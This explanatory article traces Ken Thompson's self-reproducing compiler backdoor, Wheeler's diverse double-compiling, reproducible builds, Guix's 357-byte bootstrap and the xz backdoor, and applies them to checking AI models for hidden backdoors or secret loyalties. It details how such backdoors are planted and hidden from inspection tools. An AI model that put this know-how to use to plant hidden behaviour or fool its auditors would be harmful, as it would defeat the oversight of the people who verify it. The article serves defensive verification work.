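# The trusting-trust problem in verifying AI systems and the people who control them

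## Thompson's compiler and the regress of checks

In computer security, the trusting-trust problem is that people use programs to check whether other programs are safe, and the programs they use may be corrupt. The name comes from Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. In October 1983 he received the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and explained in his lecture how he had once hidden a way into a Unix system that nobody could find by reading the system's code. He published the lecture as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

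A company may claim that its model carries no hidden instructions, or a government may promise that it has not secretly retrained a model to favour itself. A check of either claim can come out clean because the system is fine or because the verified party tampered with something in the trusted base. The verified party is the developer, government or AI system whose claims an outsider checks. The trusted base is everything that must be honest and work correctly for the check to mean anything, which can include chips, test software, records, auditors and often other AI models. A controller is any person or body able to change an AI system's training or instructions. The verified party is often a controller, but so is a single engineer with the right access.

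### Source code, compilers and executables

A computer's processor carries out simple instructions, such as copying a value, adding two values, or jumping to another instruction if a result is zero. Each instruction is encoded as a number. Programmers almost always write source code instead, which is text in a language such as C that a trained person can read. A program called a compiler then translates the source into the numbers the processor needs and stores them in a file called the executable, or binary. The computer can run this file without the source.

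An inspector who wants to know what a program does will nearly always read the source code and trust that the compiler translated it correctly into the executable that people run. A specialist can also read the executable by using a disassembler, which turns its numbers back into terse instructions, but this is slow, and the disassembler is another program that the inspector has to trust.

A compiler is a program, with its own source code and executable. The Unix C compiler was written in C, so making a new one required an older one, which came from one older still, back to a first version built by other means. Thompson's attack passes from each compiler to the next in this chain.

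### The Air Force report

Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force report he had read. He could no longer recall its title, so his reference list gives it as "Unknown Air Force Document". The report was Karger and Schell's *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (1974). Karger and Schell, both officers, had set out to break into Multics, then one of the most secure operating systems on the market. They later gave Thompson a new copy, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

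Karger and Schell had planted backdoors, which they called trap doors, in Multics. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or condition, the trigger, is present. The trigger, which might be a secret password, keeps ordinary users and quality testers from activating the backdoor by accident. Karger and Schell changed the executable, so reading the source would not reveal their backdoors, but a customer could remove them by recompiling the whole system from source. The Pentagon's contract for Multics required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to hand over the source so that this could be done, as Karger and Schell recalled in *Thirty Years Later* (2002).

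The 1974 report then described, in a single paragraph, a way round the remedy. Most of the innermost layer of Multics was written in a language called PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. An attacker could alter that compiler to detect when it was compiling part of the innermost layer and insert a backdoor into the result. The alteration could also reinsert itself whenever somebody recompiled the compiler. Karger and Schell put the cost at perhaps five times a base figure of under $4,000, and remarked that a foreign agent would readily spend sums several hundred times larger.

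They had better evidence for a simpler worry, that a backdoor planted in a development system could reach customers unnoticed. They had placed a harmless backdoor, one instruction away from being harmful, in the Multics development system at MIT, and they confirmed that Honeywell then shipped it to a machine in the Pentagon's basement. Although their report hinted at the backdoor, nobody found it until about a year after publication, when an audit at General Motors turned up an odd error message. The US government later addressed the compiler problem in its highest security grade, which required vendors to build new versions with a compiler kept under strict control.

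### The attack in three stages

Thompson built up to the attack in three stages, each of which supplies a part.

Thompson began with an old student game, which is to write a program whose output is an exact copy of its own source. The difficulty is that a program that prints a text has to contain the text, and if the text is the whole program, it has to contain itself, and so on without end. The solution is to store the text once and use it twice, as in this English version: *Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows that instruction writes out the instruction itself. Thompson's C program does the same with a list of character codes, which it prints first as a list and then as text. He stressed that such a program can easily be written by another program and can carry any amount of extra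 material, which is copied along with the rest and will include the attack.

Thompson next described how a compiler that compiles itself can depend on information missing from its source code. C lets a programmer write `\n` in text to mean "start a new line", and the compiler has to turn those two characters into one number. In the compiler's source, the relevant line amounts to "on meeting `\n`, produce `\n`". The number isn't in the source, but the line works because the compiler executable that translates it already contains the number.

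Suppose a programmer wants to add `\v`, for a vertical tab. Writing "on meeting `\v`, produce `\v`" fails because the existing executable has no rule for `\v`. So the programmer writes the number 11 instead, compiles the source, and installs the result as the new official compiler. The programmer can then replace 11 with `\v` in the source, and it will compile. From then on, each compiler executable passes the number 11 to the next, even though the number no longer appears in the source. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen. It is harmless, and every legitimate compiler of this kind does it.

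In the last stage, Thompson replaced the harmless number with a harmful rule. He altered the compiler so that, when it compiled `login` (the program that asks Unix users for their passwords), it produced a version that accepted one extra password of his choosing. Anyone glancing at the compiler's source would have seen this alteration, so he added a second one, aimed at the compiler itself. When the compiler compiled its own source, it used the self-printing trick to insert both alterations into the result. After compiling the altered source once, Thompson could install the executable and delete the alterations from the source, and the corrupt compiler would still insert them every time it recompiled itself. This is a trusting-trust attack, in which someone corrupts a tool so that it corrupts what it produces, including later copies of itself, and leaves no trace in the source.

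### One full cycle, with the original code

For decades, most people had only the lecture. In March 2023, while answering questions at a Linux conference, Thompson mentioned that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Russ Cox, who helped build the Go programming language, watched the recording that September and asked him for the code. Cox's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) publishes the program with a line-by-line commentary and runs it on an emulated Unix from the mid-1970s. The program is 99 lines of C plus a 20-line script. Cox dates it to between June 1974, the month of the Air Force report, and June 1975, the date on the files.

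Cox had expected something that analysed the structure of programs deep inside the compiler. The real thing is cruder. The compiler reads source text one line at a time, and Thompson's code looks at each line after the compiler has read it from disk and before any translation happens. If the line is the one in `login` that encrypts the password a user has just typed, the code tacks on a few more instructions, which accept the password `codenih`. ("NIH" stands for "not invented here".)

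The inserted code recognizes the compiler's own source by three particular lines that appear in order. The first line only helps identify the source. The code adds a call to its inspection routine to the second line, where the compiler reads its input. It adds a call to the self-printing routine to the third, and that routine writes out the entire program again at the end of the text. The file on disk doesn't change, but the rest of the compiler receives the altered text and translates it correctly.

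Cox took the clean source of the compiler, made a corrupt copy by hand, and compiled both with the original compiler. He then used each of the two resulting compilers to compile the clean source.

| Compiler that does the work | Source it compiles | Size of the resulting compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Clean | 10,724 bytes |
| Original | Corrupt | 12,918 bytes |
| Clean result | Clean | 10,724 bytes |
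| Corrupt result | Clean | 12,918 bytes |

The bottom row shows the attack, in which a corrupt compiler compiles clean source and produces another corrupt compiler. At first the new compiler differed from its parent in six bytes, because the executable includes the name of the source file and Cox had called the corrupt one `ccevil.c`. After one more round, the new compiler and its parent matched exactly. Cox installed the corrupt compiler, rebuilt both the compiler and `login` from clean source, and used the password `codenih` to log in as `root`, the user with full control of the system.

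The corrupt compiler is about a fifth larger than the clean one, which sounds hard to miss. But noticing it takes a clean executable to compare against, and somebody who has only ever had the corrupt compiler has none. (David Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, which brings in a second, independent compiler, is a way to get a fair comparison.)

The method is also brittle because it compares lines character by character. A programmer who reworded the password line in `login` would have disabled that half of the attack without knowing it was there. Even so, the attack still works. Cox wrote a modern version for the Go compiler, and it survived recompilation from clean source as the original did.

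### How the Bell Labs group noticed

Thompson tried the attack on colleagues in the PWB group, a team elsewhere in Bell Labs that ran its own Unix machines. Many people have told the story since, and they disagree on details.

The corrupt compiler reached PWB when someone there saw an experimental compiler on the research group's machine and grabbed it, according to McIlroy (2021), writing in a mailing-list discussion among Unix veterans titled *Thompson trojan put into practice*. Thompson says he arranged for somebody to steal it. John Mashey, who used the PWB machines, wrote in a November 1982 post, preserved in Plotnick's *Need trojan horse info* (1983), that an old compiler could seldom compile the newest compiler source, so PWB always had to take the new executable as well. He also recalled that his group had been sniping at Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, the other main author of Unix,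 over security problems, and that the attack followed soon afterwards.

A mistake gave the code away. Thompson (2021) told the same mailing list that the compiler came out one byte larger when PWB recompiled it, and gained another byte when they recompiled it again. The extra byte, he wrote, "was my bug". (Cox points out that executables on that system had an even number of bytes, so the file must have grown by two bytes every second time.) Linderman (2021) remembered a colleague, Larry Wehr, running `nm` on the compiler, possibly because of the growth. `nm` lists the names of the routines inside an executable, and one of them was not in the source. Mashey had described the same clue in 1982, and thought the group found the code only because Thompson was too lazy to disguise it.

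The accounts of how the backdoor ended agree less well. Ritchie wrote in 1982 that it lasted several months, until somebody copied in a fresh executable from another system. Thompson says that PWB fiddled with the compiler until the self-copying broke, and he is not sure they ever understood what they had. Mashey, one of the recipients, plainly thought they did, helped by Thompson having left everything lying around on the research machine. The 1982 posts probably deserve more weight because they are decades closer to the events than the other accounts.

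### Did Thompson rig the disassembler too?

*Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006), a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, gives a popular and more frightening version of the story, in which the victim never noticed the attack even after disassembling the executables, because the compiler had "rigged the disassembler, too". If so, Thompson had corrupted the tool an inspector would turn to after giving up on the source code.

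The recovered code does not support this. It looks for lines from two programs, `login` and the compiler, and contains nothing aimed at a disassembler. Ritchie's 1982 description and Thompson's lecture list the same two targets. Someone trying to tamper with PWB's inspection tools would surely have thought of `nm`, which lists every routine by name, but two people recall that `nm` gave a correct listing and exposed Thompson.

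This is not quite proof, because `nm` is not a disassembler and the recovered program is a close relative of the one in the story. Thompson did not keep the buggy version that PWB ran. Still, the claim looks like a legend that may have begun as a guess about what Thompson could have done. In *Viral Unix Compiler*, Shoppa wondered whether Thompson had doctored `od`, a tool that prints the raw contents of a file, and added that patching every such tool sounded far more complicated than the original attack. Lecture notes from NYU are more careful, stating that whether disassembly would reveal the attack depends on whether someone has bugged the disassembler.

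The legend is true in one respect. The compiler had an option that printed the source text just before translation, which would have shown the inserted lines. Thompson's code does nothing when that option is on, so he did defeat one method of inspection, though he did not try to defeat others.

### The regress, and three claims inside it

Thompson drew a broad moral from his demonstration: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He said he could have used an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode instead of the compiler, and that tampering is harder to detect at lower levels. The same argument extends to checks of any kind.

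1. To check a claim about a system, a person has to use something: a program, an instrument, a record, another person's word.
2. The result is evidence only if that thing works correctly and nobody has corrupted it.
3. That it works correctly and is free of corruption is a further claim.
4. Establishing the further claim takes another check, which again has to use something.
5. Nobody can carry out an endless series of checks, and a series that circles back to a tool already in use gives that tool no independent support.
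6. So every check that anyone completes rests, somewhere, on a thing or person that the checker takes on trust.

The reasoning behind this regress of checks seems sound, but its conclusion is weaker than it feels, because we can have excellent reasons to trust something we take on trust. Checks can also circle back, with tools of unrelated origin testing each other, and a forger would then have to corrupt them all in the same way.

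Much of the pessimism surrounding Thompson's lecture comes from conflating three claims: that every check uses some tool, that any tool could be corrupt, and that the specific party being verified can corrupt the specific tools used to check it.

It is close to a truism that every check uses some tool, even when a cook checks an oven with a thermometer. That any tool could be corrupt is a claim about what is possible, and Thompson's 99 lines made it hard to dismiss for software. Neither claim depends on who is being examined, so an inspector faces the same regress with a student handing in homework as with a state that makes its own chips and licenses its own auditors.

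Whether a particular party can corrupt the particular tools in use is a separate, factual question, and it is the only part of the problem where power matters. The answer can be no, depending on who supplied the tool, who can alter it, whether the party knew in advance which tool the inspector would pick, and how much effort the party can devote to corrupting it.

Thompson had a great deal of reach over PWB because his laboratory supplied the compiler and the custom was to take the executable along with the source. In principle he could have gone further, since a corrupt compiler can tamper with any program it compiles, including inspection tools. But each extra target would have needed its own pattern to match and its own code to insert, all without error, and he had already made a one-byte mistake. A large organisation could assign a team to this work. Ritchie promised that no distributed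 version of Unix had ever contained such a compiler, but mentioned that the National Security Agency was first acquiring the system at about that time and that there had been "considerable temptation".

Keeping the claims apart helps avoid two mistakes. The first is concluding that checking is pointless because any tool could be corrupt, which would follow only if the party could reach every tool. The second is concluding that such attacks are unimportant because they are rare. Cox observes that almost nobody checks whether the programs they run match the published source, yet far less goes wrong than one would expect. He adds that nobody needs Thompson's backdoor, because attackers have far easier methods. This is reassuring about ordinary thieves, who will take the easier route, but less so about a party that has to pass one specific inspection and has years to prepare for it.

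Thompson suggested in the subtitle of his lecture that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software than to trust the code. That was sensible advice for a Unix user in 1984, but it does not help an inspector when the party being verified wrote the software, because that party's honesty is what the inspector needs to check.

### From compilers to AI models

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are in effect enormous arithmetical formulas. The numbers in the formula, called weights, determine how the network behaves. Software sets these weights through training, repeatedly feeding the network examples, scoring its outputs, and nudging the weights towards better scores. The parts of Thompson's story correspond fairly well to the parts of this process.

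| Thompson's case | The AI case |
|---|---|
| Source code | Training data, training software and the developer's written account of how the model should behave |
| Compiler | Training |
| Executable | Weights |
| Disassembler and `nm` | Auditors, test software and tools for reading weights |
| Thompson | A controller who wants hidden behaviour in the model |

As with a compiler, the part of an AI model that people can read is not the part that runs. A developer could publish clean training data, training software and documentation, and the weights could still contain a backdoor that someone added along the way. That backdoor might be a secret loyalty, an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests.

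Yona's *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is an early attempt to apply Thompson's argument to AI. Yona starts from the premise that neural networks execute code, even though they look like tables of numbers. One of the post's comparisons is to the movfuscator, a tool that rewrites any program using only the processor's "move" instruction. The rewritten program looks like gibberish but computes the same thing as the original. Similarly, matrix multiplication may be just the means by which a network carries out some procedure.

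If so, Yona argues, anyone able to write to the weights could install a procedure of their own, including one that treats specially crafted inputs differently. This would be true even if researchers solved the problem of making AI friendly to humans. The post bases this partly on the theorem that neural networks can approximate any function. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that an attacker can find them and leave the model otherwise normal. To support the second claim, Yona cites 2022 work by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir on planting undetectable backdoors.

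The post's practical conclusion supports mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out from the weights what procedure a network carries out. Yona also notes that a corrupt compiler could infect the disassembler or any other tool that defenders use, but expects that for the foreseeable future no advanced AI system will manage to hide its weights from a defender in a similar way. That forecast concerns what a model could do by itself, whereas a human controller who also supplies the inspection software could hide the weights without the model's help.

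The analogy is loose in several places, and some of the differences make the AI case harder. A disassembler shows a specialist all of a program's instructions, and Yona is right that anyone skilled enough to read them can see Thompson's backdoor. No comparable tool exists for large neural networks, and interpretability researchers have so far recovered only pieces of what these networks compute. An auditor of a network's weights has to worry that the available tools may be rigged as well as incomplete.

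A backdoor in an AI model is less able to copy itself than Thompson's was. His compiler produced the next compiler. A training run produces a model, which ordinarily does not train anything itself, so a backdoor in its weights spreads only through copies of those weights. It can pass to a successor as Thompson's did only where the model helps make that successor, for instance by writing training data or grading the answers the successor learns from.

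The biggest difference between checking a compiler and checking a trained model is in what counts as a match with the source. When Cox compared two compilers byte by byte, he found six bytes that differed and could identify the innocent cause, because a given compiler has one correct output for a given source file. Training usually has no single correct output. Two untampered runs on the same data will normally produce different weights, because the starting values and the order of the training examples are random, and neither set of weights is wrong. An unexplained mismatch is a warning when checking a compiler, but an inspector with a set of weights and all the training data does not yet know what a match would look like.

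## Checking a compiler with a second compiler

Someone who suspects that a compiler carries Thompson's attack usually has no clean copy to compare it with. In 1998 the programmer Henry Spencer posted a few sentences on how to make one using an unrelated compiler. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out the method in detail, proved that it succeeds under stated assumptions, and tried it on four compilers.

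### Two compilations and a comparison

Wheeler writes *s* for source code and *c* for a compiler's executable.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| cA | The executable under test, which may be corrupt |
| sA | The source code that cA supposedly came from |
| cP | The parent, the compiler that supposedly turned sA into cA |
| sP | The parent's source code |
| cT | A second compiler, which Wheeler calls the trusted compiler |

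He also writes c(sP, cT) for the executable that cT produces from sP. Diverse double-compiling then takes three steps:

1. Compile the parent's source with the second compiler: `stage1 = c(sP, cT)`.
2. Compile the source of the compiler under test with the result: `stage2 = c(sA, stage1)`.
3. Compare stage2 with cA, bit for bit.

Diverse double-compiling doesn't require two compilers to produce the same executable from the same source, which they hardly ever do. Readers often object to the test because they think it does, a misunderstanding that Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes as especially hard to shake. If two C compilers each translate a small program that prints the value of 2+2, the two executables will almost certainly differ, but both will print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is another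 executable. The executables cP and stage1 differ internally because different compilers produced them, but both are translations of sP, so they should produce the same bytes when given sA. cP's output is supposedly cA, and stage1's output is stage2.

Many compilers are their own parents, because suppliers like to compile a new compiler with itself so that it benefits from its own latest improvements. In that case sP and sA are the same. The second compiler translates this source into stage1, which is an honest compiler, though perhaps a slow one. Then stage1 translates the same source into stage2, choosing machine instructions by the rules in that source. If cA is honest, it consists of the same instructions, so it matches stage2.

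Now suppose that cA contains Thompson's attack but its source is clean. The two compilations go exactly as before because neither runs cA, so cA can't insert its backdoor into their output. So stage2 is clean and doesn't match cA.

Wheeler ran both cases on a pair of small Lisp compilers by the researcher Goerigk, one correct and one deliberately corrupt. The two gave identical results on a program that computes factorials. But when the corrupt compiler was given a stub called `login`, which only returned "this is the correct login", it produced a program that returned "this is the incorrect login". Each compiler could also recompile itself from the correct source and come out unchanged, so the corrupt one would have passed the self-test that many compiler projects use.

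Wheeler then ran his test with GNU Clisp, an independent Lisp system, as cT. The result matched the correct executable and differed from the corrupt one. A list of the differences showed that the corrupt executable had a block of about 270 extra lines. The block contained copies of the `login` stub's source and the compiler's own source, neither of which an uncorrupted compiler would need to include.

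### What Wheeler proved

The main theorem concerns a match. If stage2 and cA are identical, then cA exactly corresponds to sA, which means that it does what sA specifies and does nothing more, nothing less and nothing different. In Wheeler's notation, with lsA for the language of the source and eArun for the environment in which the compiler will run:

`(stage2 = cA) -> exactly_correspond(cA, sA, lsA, eArun)`

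Apart from definitions, the proof assumes that cT translates sP accurately and that sP, when translated accurately, produces a compiler that translates sA accurately. Together these assumptions imply that stage1 translates sA accurately, so its output, stage2, exactly corresponds to sA. If cA is identical to stage2, then cA also exactly corresponds to sA. The proof does not depend on where cA came from or how ingenious its author was.

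The test would be of little use if honest compilers also failed it, so Wheeler proved separately that they pass, under some additional assumptions. The parent's executable must correspond to sP, and cA must have been produced by compiling sA with that parent. When it compiles sA, the compiler that sP describes must also be deterministic (it always gives the same output) and portable (it gives that output on every machine used in the test). Compilers can break this requirement by using random numbers, running threads in varying order, or sorting items by memory address. Most compilers meet it anyway, or will once somebody fixes the random seed, because erratic compilers are hard to debug. The second compiler does not have to be deterministic.

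The main theorem doesn't assume that the compiler is deterministic, so a nondeterministic compiler can cause a false alarm but not a false pass. A match is therefore much more informative than a mismatch. When the files differ, at least one assumption is false, but the test doesn't show which. The cause could be a backdoor in the executable or something harmless, such as a build folder with a different name.

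Wheeler first tried to write the proofs by hand and overlooked that the compilations might happen in different environments. He then used one program, prover9, to find the proofs and another, ivy, to check every step. Both programs were themselves compiled, so they could have been subverted too, but the main proof is only 19 lines long and a sceptic can follow it on paper.

### How bad the second compiler can be

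The second compiler, cT, is "trusted" only in the sense that it must translate one program, sP, accurately. The test would be circular if cT had to be perfect, but it can have bugs, and even backdoors, as long as none of them affects that translation. For example, the tester could use a compiler with a backdoor that only targets banking software.

Replacing the suspect compiler with the second one, cT, is often impractical because cT may be slow, expensive, or unable to compile much besides sP. Wheeler's better reason against it is that everything would then depend on cT, which only moves the problem. If cT is used only as a check, an attacker who wants to escape notice has to corrupt both compilers.

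To hide an attack, the two compilers also have to be corrupt in the same way. If cT inserts a different backdoor, or the same backdoor in slightly different code, stage2 will not match cA. So the chance of missing an attack is the chance that cA is corrupt multiplied by the chance that, if it is, cT carries the matching corruption. If each chance were one in a hundred, for example, an attack would escape notice one time in ten thousand. The second chance depends on how the two compilers are related. It may be tiny for products of rival companies, but it could be close to one for two compilers built on the same compromised server.

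The tester can also choose cT after the attack has taken place. An attacker who doesn't know which compiler that will be has to corrupt every plausible candidate in advance, and keep all of those corruptions working through years of updates. Wheeler suggests several ways to make this harder:

- use a compiler much older than the one under test, from a copy that nobody could have altered since
- run the test on a different operating system and a different kind of processor
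- rewrite the source in an equivalent form, so that code looking for particular lines doesn't find them
- write a small compiler privately and tell no one about it

Wheeler argues that checking a compiler with a second compiler gives the defender an easier job than the attacker. In computer security the attacker usually has the easier job, because an attacker needs only one weak point and the defender has to guard them all.

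Wheeler considers a well-known objection to relying on diversity. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different programmers write programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people find the same things difficult. Wheeler replies that those failures were honest mistakes, spread over a million test inputs. His test has a single relevant input, the compiler's source, and two teams will not both write a self-copying backdoor by accident.

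That seems right about accidents, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can reach both teams. Such an attack would be a common-cause failure, meaning one event that defeats several checks at once. The tester's advantage depends on having a choice of compilers that the verified party did not supply. C has many compilers to choose from. If a company invents its own language and publishes the only compiler for it, the tester has no independent compiler to use until somebody writes one.

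The trusted base also includes the program that compares the files and the method the tester used to obtain cA. A corrupt operating system could supply a clean file for inspection while running a different one. To avoid this, Wheeler proposes shutting the machine down and reading the file directly from its storage.

### The C compilers

Besides the two Lisp compilers, Wheeler tested two C compilers, and both gave false alarms at first. One was the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), which he checked with GCC, the standard compiler on most Linux systems. The files did not match, and after much effort he traced the difference to two causes. A known bug in tcc made it use longer forms of certain instructions than necessary, and tcc also stored a ten-byte number in a twelve-byte space without clearing the two leftover bytes. After he worked around both problems, the files matched exactly.

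Wheeler then turned to GCC to show that the method worked on a large compiler in wide industrial use. With a colleague and help from the Linux company Red Hat, he tried to check the copy of GCC that came with Fedora Linux. They couldn't, because Fedora had not kept enough information about how it had built the file for anyone to build it again. Wheeler instead compiled a copy of GCC 3.0.4 for the experiment and checked it with a compiler from Intel.

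The results differed at first. He found that GCC's build procedure, contrary to its documentation, didn't rebuild one library at the second stage, so the finished program contained code from two compilers. With the procedure corrected, the results matched exactly.

So the method scales, but the GCC test examined a compiler that nobody was using, and the Lisp test was not blind, because Wheeler knew which of the two compilers was corrupt. The demonstrations are good evidence that a match is achievable and that a corrupt compiler produces a mismatch. They also suggest that a tester who finds a mismatch should expect days or weeks of work before knowing whether it matters, and the party being verified could use that time to offer innocent explanations.

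### Evron's objection

In November 2009 Wheeler announced his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, on a mailing list about secure programming. In the discussion of the same title, Gadi Evron (2009) praised the work but said that the problem goes up and down a chain well beyond compilers, until at some point people take something on "blind faith".

Wheeler replied that a tester can widen the definition of "compiler" to include the whole operating system, given all of its source code and a second compiler able to handle it. He added that the remaining trust isn't blind, because the tester has used a separate system to check the original one. Evron answered that this was his point, since the tester now trusts the second system, which makes it "an endless process of trust".

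Evron is right that the test does not escape the regress of checks, and widening the definition of "compiler" only moves the test's boundary outwards. Wheeler concedes in his dissertation that a tester who keeps checking cT with further compilers will eventually need some other source of confidence.

But Wheeler is right that this trust is not blind. Before the test, a user has to believe that one particular compiler is clean. Afterwards, the user only has to believe that two compilers made by different people don't contain the same hidden code. That is much easier to believe, and the user can look for evidence, such as who wrote each compiler, when, and whether either had compiled the other. Each further check adds to what an attacker must have done, though calling the process endless suggests that it gains the user nothing. Wheeler's reply is only as good as the independence of the two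 compilers, however, and someone who suspects that a single organisation controls both has good reason to side with Evron.

### What a match leaves open

A match means that the source code and the executable correspond, but both could still be harmful. If the published source contains a backdoor, an executable with the same backdoor will pass. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio compiler, which was found in 2016 to be quietly adding usage-reporting code to people's programs. His test would not normally detect something like that. Reviewers still have to read the source code to find such problems, but a match spares them from reading the machine instructions.

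The timing of the test also matters. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which an attacker puts self-copying code into the source of one version of a compiler and deletes it from the source of the next. Anyone who reads only the source of the earlier and later versions will find it clean, but the later executable is corrupt because the tainted version compiled it. He advises testing every release before using it to compile anything or, failing that, testing at unpredictable times.

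The method is even harder to apply to hardware because it requires testing whether two things are equal. This is trivial for files, but no practical test exists for chips. Modern chips are very complex, and they have small harmless defects, so a sensitive comparison would keep reporting differences that don't matter. Wheeler speculated that electron microscopes could help, and he has since pointed to an X-ray technique, reported in 2019, that may be able to map a whole chip without damaging it. Researchers have shown that a saboteur at a chip factory could add a backdoor as small as a single logic gate. Contracts often forbid a chip's designers from seeing what the factory put on it, so they may not have a correct layout to compare with. A passing result would also cover only the chip tested, whereas copies of a file are easy to check against each other.

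### Reproducible builds

Missing records like Fedora's were a common problem, and a movement for reproducible builds has grown up to fix it. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source gets bit-for-bit the same program. Diverse double-compiling requires this property, which also lets several people build a program separately and compare results. If a company's official download differs from what everybody else gets, the program may have been altered on the company's machines. Independent rebuilding is designed to catch attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds, in which malware inserted a backdoor into the product during the build and left the source code clean.

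Comparing rebuilt programs won't catch Thompson's attack if everyone rebuilds with the same corrupt compiler, because they will all get the same corrupt program. Matching results are therefore weak evidence that the compiler is clean, however many people rebuild the program.

Most of the obstacles are mundane details that programs record, such as the time they were built, the name of the folder, or a list of files in whatever order the disk returned them. Others come from the platform's owner. The messaging company Telegram lets people check that its published source matches its phone apps, but Apple encrypts the apps it distributes, so checking the iPhone version requires a phone with Apple's restrictions removed.

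Debian, a large Linux distribution, aims to make all its packages reproducible and, according to Wheeler, has come a long way. Tails, an operating system built for privacy, publishes a reproducible image. The Yocto project, which produces tools for building Linux systems for devices, automatically checks that each of its builds can be repeated. Yet Wheeler, whose page lists work from as recently as January 2026, still writes that the day when everything has a reproducible build "isn't here". For software whose developers don't provide one, he recommends a weaker test, which tolerates differences such as dates and stray files that should not affect what a program does. This test is a sensible way to judge the risk of a download, but a poor way to check a party that has studied which differences it ignores.

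### Building from 357 bytes

The other remedy for Thompson's attack is to discard the old compiler executable, start from a program so small that a person can read its machine instructions, and build everything else from source, step by step. Programmers call this a bootstrappable build and the starting program the seed.

The furthest-developed example is GNU Guix, a free operating system that used to build its packages from a seed of about 250 megabytes of ready-made executables, including GCC. Guix removed GCC and its companions from the seed in 2019 and a set of basic command-line tools in 2020, which brought it down to about 60 megabytes. In 2022, Nieuwenhuizen (2022) submitted patches, titled *The Full Source Bootstrap*, to connect what remained to a seed of 357 bytes. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced in April 2023 that the change had reached all users and that more than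 22,000 packages were now built from that seed. Guix's developers believed nobody had achieved this since the birth of Unix.

The seed is a program called hex0. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits (a way of writing numbers in base 16) and writes out the byte for each pair. Its source code lists its own bytes in hexadecimal, with comments explaining them. According to the Guix manual, anyone can strip out the comments, convert the digits with standard tools and obtain the program itself, so the text and the executable are two ways of writing the same thing. Converting the text requires no compiler, so a corrupt compiler can't alter the result. A reader who knows the processor's instructions can check all 357 bytes by hand.

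Next, hex0 builds hex1, a slightly more convenient tool of the same kind. Several more small tools follow, each built with the ones before, up to M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C. M2-Planet builds GNU Mes, which combines an interpreter for the language Scheme with a C compiler written in Scheme. From Mes onwards, the process resembles an ordinary build, with simple C compilers building more capable ones until one can build GCC.

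LWN's *The Guix (almost) full-source bootstrap* (2023) added a cautious word to the project's own headline, and with reason. Several things outside the 357 bytes still have to be honest:

- **The kernel**, the core of the operating system, which loads the seed and every later program and could alter any of them. The notes in *guix bootstrap* (2023) record an ambition to run the first steps on a bare machine with no kernel.
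- **The driver program**, a ready-made copy of an interpreter called Guile that launches the builds. At about 25 megabytes, it is some 70,000 times the size of the seed.
- **The processor**, and whatever software the manufacturer has built into the machine.

Some packages also depended on compilers that were not built from the seed. More than 1,700 packages used one that apparently had a separate origin, the main compiler for the language Haskell.

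Despite these limits, starting from the 357 bytes prevents Thompson's attack, because a backdoor in an old GCC executable can no longer copy itself into a new one. An attacker would now have to work through the kernel, the driver or the processor, and would need code there that recognises a long series of small, unfamiliar programs and alters the right one. This is possible, but much harder than what Thompson did.

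The two remedies also work well together. Developers compiled GNU Mes on three systems, Guix, Nix and Debian, with three different major versions of GCC, and got the same executable every time. Wheeler calls this the first publicly acknowledged use of his method on a real program by anyone but himself. He also points out that all three systems used GCC, the Linux kernel and the same basic C library, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent systems would be. The developers later repeated the test with tcc.

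Work on the remaining items continues. Laurent Huberdeau's *A Fully Reproducible C Toolchain Rooted on POSIX Shell*, which Wheeler lists among related work, appeared in January 2026. A shell is the program that interprets commands typed on a Unix-like system, and many independent versions exist. Starting from a shell means trusting something much larger than 357 bytes, but a tester could run the same steps under several unrelated shells and compare the results. As for the processor, Gabriel Somlo has built a complete computer on a reprogrammable chip, whose manufacturer can't easily know what the chip will be used for. The computer can run Linux and rebuild its own software. In 2020 it ran at about 65 megahertz, a small fraction of an ordinary computer's speed.

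### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to xz Utils, a compression package found on nearly every Linux system, and discovered that its two latest releases contained a backdoor that let anyone with a certain secret key run commands remotely on affected machines. One of the package's maintainers, known only as Jia Tan, had planted it after spending more than two years doing useful work on the project and winning the trust of the man who ran it.

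A clean compiler would not have prevented Jia Tan's backdoor. Jia Tan had hidden the harmful code, already compiled, in files that looked like test data, along with instructions that unpacked it during the build. Diverse double-compiling would have shown that the compiler was clean, but that compiler would still have produced a backdoored library. Anyone who rebuilt the package from the official release would have got the same library, bit for bit, and a system bootstrapped from a 357-byte seed would also have built the backdoor into it.

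Reproducible builds could have helped expose the xz backdoor. The instructions that unpacked it were in the release archives, which most Linux distributions build from, but not in the public repository where developers work. Somebody who built xz from the repository would have got a clean library, and might have asked why it differed from the official one. But Jia Tan also had permission to change the repository. Leaving the instructions out of it made them less likely to be noticed, and a bolder attacker could have included them and relied on nobody reading them closely.

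Both remedies protect an honest author's source code from corruption on its way to the user. But when the party being verified writes the source, it does not need to corrupt a compiler if it can put what it wants in the source and expect reviewers to miss it.

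## Compilers that add a backdoor to a neural network

Developers often compile a trained neural network before releasing it, as they do with ordinary programs. Researchers train the network in a general-purpose framework such as PyTorch, which stores it as weights plus a description of the calculation that uses them. In that form it runs slowly, and on a phone it may not run at all. So developers use a deep-learning compiler to turn it into an executable for one kind of chip. The compiler merges some operations, rearranges others to suit the hardware, and then produces machine instructions. An auditor who tested the model only before this step has not tested what users will run.

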